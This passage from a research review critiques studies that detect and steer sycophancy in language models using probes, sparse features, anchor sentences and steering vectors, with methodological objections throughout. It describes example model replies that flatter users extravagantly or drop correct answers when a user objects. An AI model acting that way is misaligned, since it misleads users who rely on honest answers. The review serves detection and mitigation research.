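The Gemini judges' low scores make the probes look far better than a capable reader. Much of the gap may come from the labels, which record how often and in which direction the model rewrote a reply, not whether a reader would call it sycophantic. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), those labelled neutral averaged 6.04, with a median of 8. One of them answers Liam, a barista who thinks bands lose their artistry when they sign to major record labels. It praises his passion for underground music and leans toward the option he favours.

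A judge can reasonably call such a reply sycophantic, but here that counts as an error. The instructions told the judge to choose "sycophancy" over "neither" when in doubt, if the reply validated a false premise at all. A judge that classified every −3 and +3 reply correctly but called every neutral reply sycophantic would score 66.7%, close to what the judges achieved on three of the four sets. The probes had an advantage because they learned from their training data to treat a first draft as neutral.

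The extreme levels are also very easy to tell apart. At +3, the model addresses Liam in capitals as "most supreme and exquisite" and declares itself awestruck. At −3, it suggests that he is unwilling or even unable to think critically. Most people could distinguish these replies from the text alone, but Bohacek and colleagues report no text baseline. They did train probes on the ordinary residual stream at 11 layers, without an autoencoder, and accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 97.3%. Even at layer 5 it was 95.3%. They take this to mean that the signal is spread through the network, but accuracy would also be high at every layer if the task requires little more than detecting differences in wording.

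Their own analysis of the replies suggests that the levels measure flattery. A language model rated 175 replies on seven attributes, each from 0 to 4. The table gives the averages for three of the attributes at selected levels.

| Attribute | −3 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Conformity to the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 |

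Flattery reaches its maximum after one rewrite. The most "sycophantic" replies, at +3, conform to the user's beliefs less than the neutral drafts do. The total activation of the detector's features has a rank correlation of 0.75 with flattery but only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs. Random sets of features of the same size had an average correlation of 0.11 with belief conformity.

Bohacek and colleagues interpret these correlations as evidence that the features track sycophancy and not surface confounds, since flattery, over-eagerness and submissive language are all aspects of sycophancy. That is fair for sycophantic praise, but the questions come from a test of opinion sycophancy, about which the features seem to carry no information. A detector that works this well on florid praise might miss a model that gives the user's political view as its own without flattery.

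Even for praise, the features may respond mainly to extravagant examples. Their automatic labels include "God's omnipresence and timeless nature" and instructions for throat care with lozenges. Bohacek and colleagues relabelled these as features of divine flattery and of praise that describes someone's words as sweet nectar, because such texts activated them most. The new labels fit the rewrites, but a feature for divine flattery may well not activate when a model tells a user that a mediocre essay is excellent.

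A researcher can inspect each sparse feature and discard it, as the lozenge example shows, but sparse features don't necessarily detect sycophancy better. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that, in Gemma-2 models, a sycophancy probe on autoencoder features was less accurate than one on the residual stream but easier to interpret, because a handful of its weights were large and the rest were close to zero. Any linear probe takes very little compute and gives the same text the same score every time, whereas an LLM judge needs an extra model call for each answer.

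Bohacek and colleagues also steered with their features, mainly to check that the features affect behaviour. They scored replies to 50 scenarios for emotional validation, indirectness and unquestioning acceptance of the user's framing. The average score was 0.33 with the features set to zero, 0.43 with a persona vector and 0.33 with the better of two system prompts. The comparison includes no average for the unsteered model, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them reduced sycophancy.

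### The sentences that commit a model to an answer

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They took readings during this reasoning and looked for the sentences that turn the model toward the user's mistake.

Their test cases are school science questions. The user first talks about a personal worry or experience for a few turns, then asks the question and suggests a wrong answer. They used this build-up because "I think it's X" alone rarely changed these models' answers. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time in ten neutral attempts, which is a mild requirement, since a model that gets six out of ten right may still be quite unsure.

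To find out what a sentence does, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model finish 20 times. They then did the same just after it. If acc is the share of these continuations (called rollouts) that end in the correct answer, the importance of sentence k is

Imp(k) = acc(before k) − acc(after k).

Suppose 16 of 20 continuations that start just before a sentence reach the right answer, but only 4 of 20 that start just after it do. The sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one at −0.5 or below is a correct-reasoning anchor. In one example, the user's grandmother lived in a Japanese village that a tsunami destroyed. The model was reasoning toward the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it mentioned the village and began to favor tidal waves.

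This label is much better than a rewrite level or a judge's opinion of tone because it records what changed the outcome, so two sentences with similar wording can get different labels. It isn't quite a label for deference, because a sentence can also mislead the model by being plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the anchors from one model into six types. The largest, at 41%, was false rationalisation, meaning wrong arguments that sounded right. Anchors in which the model openly adopted the user's suggestion made up only 22%.

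The reported anchor counts are also hard to reconcile with the labeling rule. For the Llama model, Duszenko and colleagues report 1,462 sycophantic anchors and say that 87% of its 101 sycophantic conversations contain at least one strong anchor, which makes about 17 anchors in each of those conversations. Accuracy can fall by 0.5 that many times only if it keeps recovering. The falls would add up to at least 8.5 and the recoveries to at least 7.5, which takes at least eight more sentences even if each one lifts accuracy from 0 to 1. The reasoning would therefore need at least 25 sentences, with accuracy swinging back and forth throughout, but the average length was about 20. Either these conversations are very unusual, or some of the labels don't follow the stated rule.

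The probes read the last token of each sentence, at a layer in the final quarter of the network. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. The last two columns come from a separate comparison in the January preprint by Duszenko (2026) alone, which set the importance threshold at 0.2.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Read at end of prompt | Read at anchor | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Word counts, threshold 0.2 |
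|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6 | 55.1 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3 | 66.7 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8 | 68.3 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

Accuracies of 74% to 85% are lower than most others in this field, but the task is harder because both classes are sentences from the same kind of reasoning about the same kind of question. The accuracies would be inflated if sentences from one conversation appeared in both the training and test data. Duszenko and colleagues describe their splits as random and don't mention keeping each conversation's sentences together.

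### Whether the prompt already decides

Probes at the end of the prompt scored 55.1% on Llama and 63% to 68% on the other three models. The researchers call these scores "close to" chance and conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt, but only Llama's score fits that description. In the smallest Qwen model, probes scored 18.3 points above chance at the end of the prompt and 26.8 points above chance at the anchor, so about two thirds of the signal was present before the reasoning began. In Falcon and the larger Qwen model, the share was over half.

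A low score at the prompt also wouldn't rule out an early decision. Duszenko and colleagues don't say which classes these probes had to separate. If the classes were anchors and neutral sentences, many sentences from one conversation would share the same prompt activation, so no probe could use it to predict which sentences would become anchors. One could test for an early decision by labeling each conversation sycophantic or correct and predicting that label from the prompt.

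Accuracy does rise toward the anchor, most steeply over the last few tokens. But by then the model has nearly finished a sentence such as the one about the tsunami, so a reader of the text would have grown more confident too.

### Where word counts beat the probe

Whether the probe outperformed word counts depended on the model. The probe was 15.2 points ahead in Llama, the two methods were about equal in the two Qwen models, and word counts did better by 8.7 points in Falcon. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, the probes led by 5.1 and 3.1 points in the Qwen models. Duszenko infers that strong commitment to a wrong answer involves an internal state that isn't visible in the wording, perhaps because the model has to suppress its stored knowledge.

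The Llama result is the best evidence in these studies that activations can add information beyond the text, but it isn't conclusive. The activation at the end of a sentence depends on everything before it, including the user's story and suggestion. If the word-count classifier was given only the sentence, part of the gap may come from earlier text. A fairer comparison would use a language model given the whole conversation up to that point. A simpler baseline, which checked for the word "user", scored between 50% and 56%, so that word alone doesn't explain the result. Vocabulary in general still could, since word counts reached 72% to 77%.

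Duszenko and colleagues offer an architectural explanation for the Falcon result. Falcon combines attention with state-space components, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token outside the residual stream. The sycophancy signal may be in that summary, where the probes can't detect it. As evidence, they report that the probes worked only at layer 15 and fell to exactly 50% at layers 21, 27 and 34. But the 79.3% in the table comes from layer 34, and the two layer-34 figures can't both be right for the same task. Until someone resolves this, the simpler conclusion is that the probe on Falcon is worse than counting words.

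They also tried to predict how strongly a model leaned toward the user, measured at each sentence as the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of the suggested one. A linear predictor explained between 14% and 46% of the variation, and a small non-linear network explained between 48% and 74%. The linear figures are the relevant ones for detecting sycophancy with a single direction, which explained less than a quarter of the variation in Falcon and the larger Qwen model.

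### Showing a judge a steered alternative

A steering vector can also aid detection without a projection. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steer the model toward honesty, have it write a second reply to the same prompt, and show an LLM judge both replies. The second reply gives the judge a comparison. From a single warm review of a poem, for example, a judge cannot tell how warm the model would have been otherwise. The judge scores both replies, but they use only the original's score.

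The vector comes from optimisation on a single example, whose prompt encourages a dishonest reply. The optimisation adjusts the vector, which is added at layer 10, to maximise the probability the model assigns to an honest reply. In the sycophancy test, Gemma-2-2B reviewed 300 short poems twice, once after the user said "I really like the poem" and once after a request to answer objectively. The AUROC measures how well the judge's sycophancy scores separate the two sets of reviews.

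With GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, the AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.848. With the full GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.957 to 0.907. The pattern reversed on a second dataset, which covered forms of manipulation such as false urgency and invented credentials. There, the weakest judge's AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.730, and the strongest judge's rose from 0.846 to 0.911. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that a comparison helps a judge that is capable enough to use it and still has room to improve. This explanation fits all four results, but it would be more convincing if it had been made as a prediction beforehand.

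They add that nearly all the gains come from pairs of replies that the judge had ranked wrongly on its own. For the weakest judge on poems, the AUROC on those pairs rose from 0.491 to 0.818, while on the other pairs it fell from 0.952 to 0.890. Some of this would happen with any second opinion, because a fresh attempt will usually do better on the cases a noisy judge got wrong and worse on the rest. This selection effect doesn't apply to the overall rise to 0.848, which covers all the pairs.

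The losses with strong judges may come from the steered alternative. If steering makes the model harsher as well as more honest, a fair but friendly review will look like flattery by comparison. This method still has an advantage over projection because the judge sees what the same model would have written when steered, which is close to the behavioural test of asking with and without the user's opinion. A bad steered reply also does limited harm because no user reads it.

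### How many flags would be right

Sycophantic examples are common in all these tests, often making up a third or half of the data. They may be much rarer in ordinary use, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are sycophantic and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest answers. So 45 of its 140 flags are correct, or about 32%. In general, if π is the share of sycophantic answers, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

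πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The anchor probes' balanced accuracy was below 90% in their main test. With 85% detection and 15% false alarms, the share of correct flags drops to about 23%. For nine in ten flags to be correct at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%. A test set of 60 replies is too small to measure a rate that low, because a detector with no false alarms among 40 honest replies could still have a true false-alarm rate of several percent.

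The same detector is far more useful where sycophancy is common. Gemma gave up about 40% of its correct answers when a user objected, and at that prevalence roughly 86% of flags would be correct. Someone could therefore run the detector only on conversations where the user has just pushed back, or use it to choose which answers to review. In the original example, a reviewer who reads the 140 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 finds 45 of the 50 sycophantic ones.

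A second detector could check the flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would keep about 40 of the 45 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. That independence is doubtful, because a projection and a judge that both mistake warmth for sycophancy will tend to misclassify the same answers. False alarms may also be more common in use than in testing, because the non-sycophantic replies in Bohacek and colleagues' tests were rude rejections and first drafts, whereas much of what an assistant writes in ordinary use is agreement with people who are right.

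## Transfer across kinds of sycophancy, tasks and prompt formats

To test whether a direction detects sycophancy beyond the data it was learned from, researchers learn it on one set of examples, apply it unchanged to another, and compare it with a direction learned on the second set. The second set may contain a different kind of sycophancy, a different subject, or users who sound like experts instead of casual speakers. The comparison helps show whether a low score on the second set means that the first direction doesn't transfer or that sycophancy there is hard to detect with any direction.

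The sparse-feature detector of Bohacek and colleagues kept its accuracy on new subjects, while the attention-head directions of Genadi and colleagues lost much of their steering effect on MMLU and ARC. Success at detection doesn't guarantee success at steering, or vice versa. Detection can transfer without steering if a direction separates the new answers by wording or subject matter that later layers ignore. A direction can also still steer the model when the new answers don't differ along it.

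### Factual and opinion sycophancy in two models

Baez and colleagues ran both tests between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the tests' logic from neuropsychology, where the best evidence that two abilities are separate is that brain damage can remove either one and leave the other intact.

Each conversation has four messages, and GPT-5-mini wrote the first two. In the factual set, the user states something false and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion set, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees from a more neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study writes the final reply. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion ones, while Llama gave in on 34% of the factual conversations and 44%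 of the opinion ones.

Baez and colleagues made most of their design choices to stop a probe from succeeding for trivial reasons. They controlled for the topic, the wording of the objection, the number of turns, where the reply ends, whether the user speaks in the first or third person, and whether the user asks a question. They also removed the longest and shortest conversations until sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples had the same average length. But they don't describe checking whether Gemma or Llama had learned the facts, so a model may sometimes have abandoned GPT-5-mini's correction for lack of knowledge.

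The table gives the AUROC of each probe on conversations that its training data did not include.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on factual | Trained on opinion | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues compare each probe's score on its own test set with its score on the other probe's test set. In Gemma the score falls by 0.07 for the factual probe and 0.06 for the opinion probe, and in Llama by 0.30 and 0.22. These drops reflect both how well the probe's direction fits the other kind of sycophancy and how difficult each test set is. If we instead compare the two probes on the same conversations, Gemma's factual probe scores only 0.02 below the opinion probe on opinions, but its opinion probe scores 0.11 below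 the factual probe on facts. Gemma's factual probe therefore transfers well to opinions, while its opinion probe transfers noticeably less well to facts. The corresponding gaps in Llama are 0.31 and 0.21, so the probes transfer worse in Llama than in Gemma by both measures.

The last column shows that a probe trained on half of each dataset scored 0.92 on both kinds in Llama, where the transfer scores were poor. If the two kinds differed along perpendicular directions, with equal scatter in every direction, the best compromise direction would score about 0.83 on each. The slight overlap implied by the transfer scores would raise this by only a few hundredths. Llama's activations therefore probably contain a direction that works well for both kinds, and the single-kind probes did not find it because other cues worked just as well on their own data. For detection, the poor transfer can be fixed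 by training on both kinds.

Gemma's good transfer may be partly due to repeated wording. In two published examples where Gemma refuses to give in, one about a religious doctrine and one about the usefulness of mathematics, its reply opens with "Okay, I understand you disagree." When it gives in, it calls the user "absolutely right to challenge me" in one example and "absolutely correct to question" in the other. A classifier that counted words would probably transfer quite well from one kind of sycophancy to the other. Baez and colleagues report word-count baselines only within each kind, where they did better on Gemma than on Llama. Part of the difference between the models could therefore be that Gemma concedes in stock phrases whatever the subject, while Llama's phrasing varies more.

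### Steering with the other kind's vector

They steered with mean-difference vectors of length 1, added at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. They used only coefficients at which no more than 10% of the replies became unclear. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest sycophancy rates each vector produced.

| Model | Sycophancy measured | Vector from the same kind | Vector from the other kind |
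|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama | Factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama | Opinion | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy are interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of +0.84. In Llama, the cosine similarity is −0.11, and steering one kind of sycophancy with the other kind's vector has a third to a half of the effect of using its own. This falls short of the neuropsychological ideal of a clean dissociation, because steering with the factual vector also affected opinion sycophancy. The factual half of the Llama result is also uncertain, because even the factual vector changed the factual sycophancy rate by only 22 points, and Baez and colleagues suspect that it picked up spurious features of the dataset.

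They then tested whether distinguishing the two kinds of sycophancy helps to reduce it in Llama. One intervention used a single vector computed from both datasets, and the lowest rates it achieved were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. The other added the factual and opinion vectors together, each with its own coefficient, and its lowest rates were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy.

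The gain on opinions may well be real, but the comparison favours the two-vector method because its search covers a grid of settings instead of a line. The test set had only about 100 conversations of each kind in each trial, so the factual gain of 2 points is about two conversations. Each minimum also comes from its own search, whereas anyone using the method would need one pair of coefficients that works for both kinds, or a way to tell in advance which kind a conversation involves.

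The test set was balanced, so the unsteered rate should have been near 50%, and a vector with a range of 22 points could not have lowered it below about 28%. But the vector built from both datasets lowered factual sycophancy to 11%. Unless the second experiment used larger coefficients, adding opinion examples made the vector much better at reducing factual sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama represents factual and opinion sycophancy separately.

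As a third line of evidence, Baez and colleagues plotted final-layer activations along the direction that best separates sycophantic from honest replies across both kinds of sycophancy. The classes barely overlap in either model, but the plots are better left out of the argument. Each activation has about 4,000 numbers and there are only 2,000 conversations per model, so a clean split means little. In Llama, the plotted classes are 6.4 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of almost 1, while the probe trained on both kinds reached 0.92 on unseen conversations. The same direction also accounts for 84.7% of the variance in Llama's activations, and if a component that large separated both kinds, the probes should have transferred easily.

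### Three modes of sycophancy, or three prompts

Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to tell factual conversations from opinion ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in both models. It did equally well when neither conversation was sycophantic, so it presumably detected the kind of claim under discussion. Two kinds of sycophancy can therefore be perfectly separable in Gemma and still share a sycophancy direction. This bears on a more ambitious claim in *Gotta Catch them all*.

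The researchers divide sycophancy into three modes by motive. In the passive affiliative mode, someone agrees out of warmth and a wish for harmony. In strategic ingratiation, they flatter to win approval or advantage. In the defensive conflict-avoidant mode, they yield because disagreement feels risky. Each mode is defined by traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality. Strategic ingratiation, for example, combines high flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity. The researchers treat the modes as hypotheses and don't claim that a model has such motives.

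Three fixed system prompts, each describing a different type of sycophantic person, induced the three modes in Gemma-2-9B. A fourth prompt described a balanced and honest person. Each prompt was paired with the same 948 situations. In one, a respected doctor praises Sarah for looking after her health while she has private doubts about her treatment. Under all three sycophantic personas, the model accepts the praise and doesn't mention the doubts. Under the balanced and honest persona, it thanks the doctor and mentions some questions.

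Linear probes on activations at the last token of the prompt identified the persona with 100% accuracy on held-out situations, from layer 14 (the earliest layer examined) onward. A clustering algorithm recovered the four groups without labels, but the "text-only classifier" in the abstract was right only 57.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the internal states are distinct even though the outputs are similar.

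This comparison can't support that conclusion. The text-only classifier, GPT-4o-mini, read each reply and guessed which of five conditions had produced it, so random guessing would score 20%. The fifth condition was an instruction to resist sycophancy. Unlike the probes, GPT-4o-mini had no training on labelled replies. More importantly, the probes read activations from a context that still contained the persona description, which was worded identically in every situation. A program that searched the prompt for one phrase would also be right every time. Splitting the data by situation doesn't fix this, because the same description appears in both the training and test sets. Probes could presumably distinguish four instructions to write about different sports just as accurately.

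To address this problem, the researchers wrote 80 more scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The situations themselves were meant to bring out the modes. A vulnerable person seeks reassurance in the affiliative scenarios, a promotion or recognition is at stake in the ingratiating ones, and someone threatens anger or retaliation in the conflict-avoidant ones. New probes trained on these scenarios distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy (58 of 60) at layer 18.

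Removing the persona removes one cue, but a tearful friend and a furious boss are still easy to tell apart from the text. The researchers report no text baseline for these scenarios, and they concede that the separability may reflect regularities in how the situations read. They also took activations only from before the reply, so the test doesn't show that the model gave a sycophantic reply in any of the scenarios.

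### A transferred direction with the wrong threshold

The probe trained on personas scored 35% at layer 18, where chance is 33%, when applied unchanged to the scenarios without personas. The persona prompts shift every activation by a large constant amount, so boundaries drawn in one setting are in the wrong place in the other.

Suppose each activation were a single number, with the three modes at 10, 11 and 12 with persona prompts and at 3, 4 and 5 without them. Boundaries at 10.5 and 11.5 would put all the new scenarios in the first mode. If we subtract each setting's own average, the modes lie at −1, 0 and 1 in both settings, and boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 separate them. The researchers did this subtraction for every number in the activation and also divided each one by its standard deviation. Accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and to 81.7% at layer 22, the best of the six layers.

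A user of such a detector could make the same correction only with a batch of new conversations in roughly the same mix as the training data. If every conversation in the batch were conflict-avoidant, subtracting the average would remove the signal the detector is meant to find. The correction also helped much less with the most important distinction, whether a scenario involves sycophantic pressure at all. Even after the correction, the probe was much less accurate when the test included neutral scenarios, the only class without that pressure. Its accuracy at layer 22 was then 50%, where chance is 25%.

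*Gotta Catch them all* also contains evidence for a common direction. The three modes' average activation shifts from the neutral persona had cosine similarities between 0.63 and 0.87. Some similarity is expected because the same neutral activations are subtracted from each mode. If a, b and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, a − c and b − c have a cosine of about 0.5. The observed values are higher, so the personas probably share something beyond the subtracted neutral activations, but the similarities don't establish whether it is sycophancy or merely playing an accommodating character.

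Showing that the three modes have separate mechanisms would require causal evidence, and the study's causal evidence is mixed at best. The researchers switched off 96 attention heads one at a time. For 26 of them, this disrupted the affiliative mode at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, but no head was selective for ingratiation or conflict avoidance. Removing the directions specific to a mode had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The researchers haven't yet tried to steer the model from one mode into another, which would be a much more direct test. So far, the study shows that Gemma's activations record which persona or social situation is in the prompt, but not whether the modes have separate mechanisms.

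### Moving a vector to a new prompt

Any steering vector in real use will have to work under different system prompts, which is a smaller shift than a change in the kind of sycophancy. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of steering across system prompts. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model, with 40 datasets covering personality, political and ethical views, risky behaviours and sycophancy.

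They measured behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the average logit difference as the steering coefficient goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 give averages of −1, 0.5 and 2, the steerability is 1.5. To measure transfer, they divide the steerability of a vector from elsewhere by that of a vector learned in the new setting:

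relative steerability = s(v_A, on B) / s(v_B, on B).

If the native vector has a slope of 1.5 and the imported one 0.9, relative steerability is 0.6.

Tan and colleagues learned vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts in which the user asked for more or less of the behaviour. They also took vectors learned from prompts whose system message encouraged the behaviour and applied them to prompts in which the user discouraged it, and the reverse. Vectors that worked well in their original setting mostly still worked in the new one. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But on average the vectors had less effect in the new setting, especially in Qwen.

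A vector tended to transfer better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, although the relationship was weak. This is a drawback for suppressing sycophancy, because steering is most needed when a prompt has pushed the model away from its ordinary behaviour.

Dataset averages also hid questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerability. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. One cause was the answer format. Although (A) and (B) were balanced in the training data, the model was often easier to steer toward one letter than the other, and which letter depended on the dataset. Balancing the training data removes the letter from the average vector but can't make the model respond equally to that vector whichever letter is correct.

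Steerability depended mostly on the dataset. The rank correlation between the two models' steerabilities was 0.77, even though the models differ in architecture and training data. The main results pool all 40 datasets, so they don't show how many sycophancy questions moved the wrong way. Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice results give some reason to suspect that many did, since Llama 2's average sycophancy score fell both when they added the vector and when they subtracted it.

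### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why some datasets are much easier to steer than others. He used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets from Perez and colleagues, building each vector from 250 contrast pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

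More data would not have helped much, because for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Braun found two better predictors in the activations that produce the vector. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each contrast pair's activation difference and the mean difference. If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are equally long, but their mean is only (1, 0) and the cosine similarities are 0.32, so adding that mean to an activation reproduces little of either pair's difference.

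The length of the steering vector relative to the individual differences also shows how closely they align with it. If all the differences have length L, the length of their mean is L times their average cosine with that mean. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of around 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

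Braun's other predictor is separability, measured by the discriminability index, d′. He projected the training activations onto the steering vector and divided the distance between the two class averages by the standard deviation within the classes. For bell-shaped scores, d′ values of 1 and 2 correspond to AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.92. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Reading and steering tend to succeed on the same datasets when both use the same mean-difference vector. The activations came from answer letters that Braun supplied, so the correlation doesn't show that reading works on answers the model chose freely.

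Braun infers that some behaviours are unreliable to steer because the model doesn't represent them along a single line. That may be true, but the answer letter could also produce low agreement. When the option showing the behaviour is (A) in half of the pairs, each difference contains the behaviour plus or minus the difference between the letters. For example, the differences could be (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number is a weak behaviour and the second is a strong letter effect. A behaviour represented along a single line could therefore still have a low agreement score. Braun notes that his results are correlations and that he cannot manipulate the representation to test for a cause.

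### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

Braun also asked whether better training prompts would produce more reliable vectors. He varied whether the prompt ended with an answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples, which gave seven usable combinations. Averaged over all datasets, the vectors from each type of prompt moved answers in the intended direction, but each type also moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way, and none was clearly best.

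For the same behaviour, vectors from two types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, lowest when only one type had an answer attached. Yet the types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. Two almost perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar average effects on behaviour, so the cosine of −0.11 between Llama's factual and opinion vectors is weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of sycophancy separately. The poor steering transfer that Baez and colleagues measured directly is much better evidence.

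Directional agreement also has limits as a predictor. Prompts that began with an instruction and had no answer attached produced very high agreement, and ten pairs were enough to determine the vector for most datasets. Every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences pointed the same way, much as the fixed personas made the three modes of sycophancy easy to separate. But the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Choosing prompts by agreement would therefore tend to favor the most repetitive wording.

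Braun tested every vector on the plain multiple-choice format, which may have favoured vectors from similar prompts. Vectors from different types of prompt agreed much less on individual questions than on whole datasets, and some pairs were negatively correlated. In those pairs, the questions that one vector moved most in the intended direction tended to be those that the other moved least or pushed the wrong way. Two vectors can reduce a behaviour by the same average amount while changing different answers, so a transfer test that compares only the averages can miss a failure to transfer.

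## Tests that separate deference from agreement

A direction that transfers well to new topics and prompts may still encode agreement in general rather than deference, because the usual contrast pairs don't distinguish the two. Such a direction would flag a model for agreeing that the Earth is round, and steering against it would make the model less likely to agree.

Controls on the answer format can rule out a preference for one answer letter, but not a general tendency to agree. Yang and colleagues, for example, measure how far steering shifts the model toward the option that sides with the user, separately from any shift toward one letter. To rule out a general tendency to agree, researchers need cases in which agreeing is the right answer.

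### Both sides of each topic

Buchan uses what he calls dual-stance evaluation to separate deference from agreement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talks to a user who holds one view and, in a separate conversation, to a user who holds the opposite view. The prompt tells the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, give its genuine opinion and answer yes or no. The 25 topics include matters of taste, more contested opinions, common misconceptions and hard facts. Buchan samples 20 answers for each side of each topic.

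Testing both sides of a question can show whether a model's agreement is sycophantic or reflects a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, so it apparently has a stable preference for books. In contrast, it agreed with 100% of the tea drinkers and 95% of the coffee drinkers. Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Five were matters of taste, and the other two were classical music versus pop and whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs.

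He then steered with the mean difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8. Agreement fell by 88.9% from 93.2% on the sycophantic topics, and by 14.3% from 95.7% on correct statements of hard fact. These reductions could be relative or in percentage points, but either way sycophantic agreement ended between 4% and 10%, and factual agreement at about 82%. The two reductions differed by 74.6%, compared with 7.3% for a random direction tested on some of the items.

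The vector is therefore not specific to deference, and the usual one-sided test would have missed this. The model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so steering had almost no agreement to remove. The damage shows up only when the user says the Earth is round.

The 14.3% figure is also slightly favourable. The 95.7% baseline matches five of the six hard facts and leaves out the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted 55% of the time. Over all six, the reduction was 20%.

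### Whether the vector only says no

Buchan argues that the similar baselines rule out a uniform push toward "no", since it should have lowered both kinds of agreement equally. The baselines don't settle this, because sampled answers are a poor measure of how strongly a model favors a response it nearly always gives. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is 0.97 for tea and 0.9999 for a round Earth. In 20 samples, both would look like near-total agreement. But their log-odds are about 3.5 and 9.2, so lowering both by 5 would cut agreement about tea to 18% and leave agreement about the Earth above 98%.

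The common misconceptions support his conclusion better. The model agreed with the correct side of these only about 48% of the time on average, so high initial confidence can't explain why agreement fell so little. Lowering agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 10% takes a shift of about −4.8 in log-odds. The same shift would have taken agreement with the correct side of every misconception below 5%, but average agreement fell by only 20%. The vector affects all these kinds of agreement, but some much more than others.

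Buchan could also predict which topics steering would affect. The lower of the model's agreement rates with a topic's two sides correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Part of this correlation may arise because agreement with a side the model already rejects can't fall, which limits the total effect. The prediction was far off for one new topic, the ethics of zoos. The model agreed 73% of the time that zoos are unethical and 87% of the time that they are ethical, but steering had an effect of only 24%, where the regression predicted 72%.

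The yes-or-no format can misclassify answers to statements worded as denials. If a model answers "Vaccines do not cause autism" with "No, they don't", it agrees with the statement, but a parser that goes by the first word records disagreement. The model accepted the four affirmatively worded hard facts at least 95% of the time, and the two worded as denials 83% and 55% of the time. Some of the apparent loss of factual agreement under steering could therefore be a switch from "yes" to "no" without a change in meaning.

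### What the geometry means for a detector

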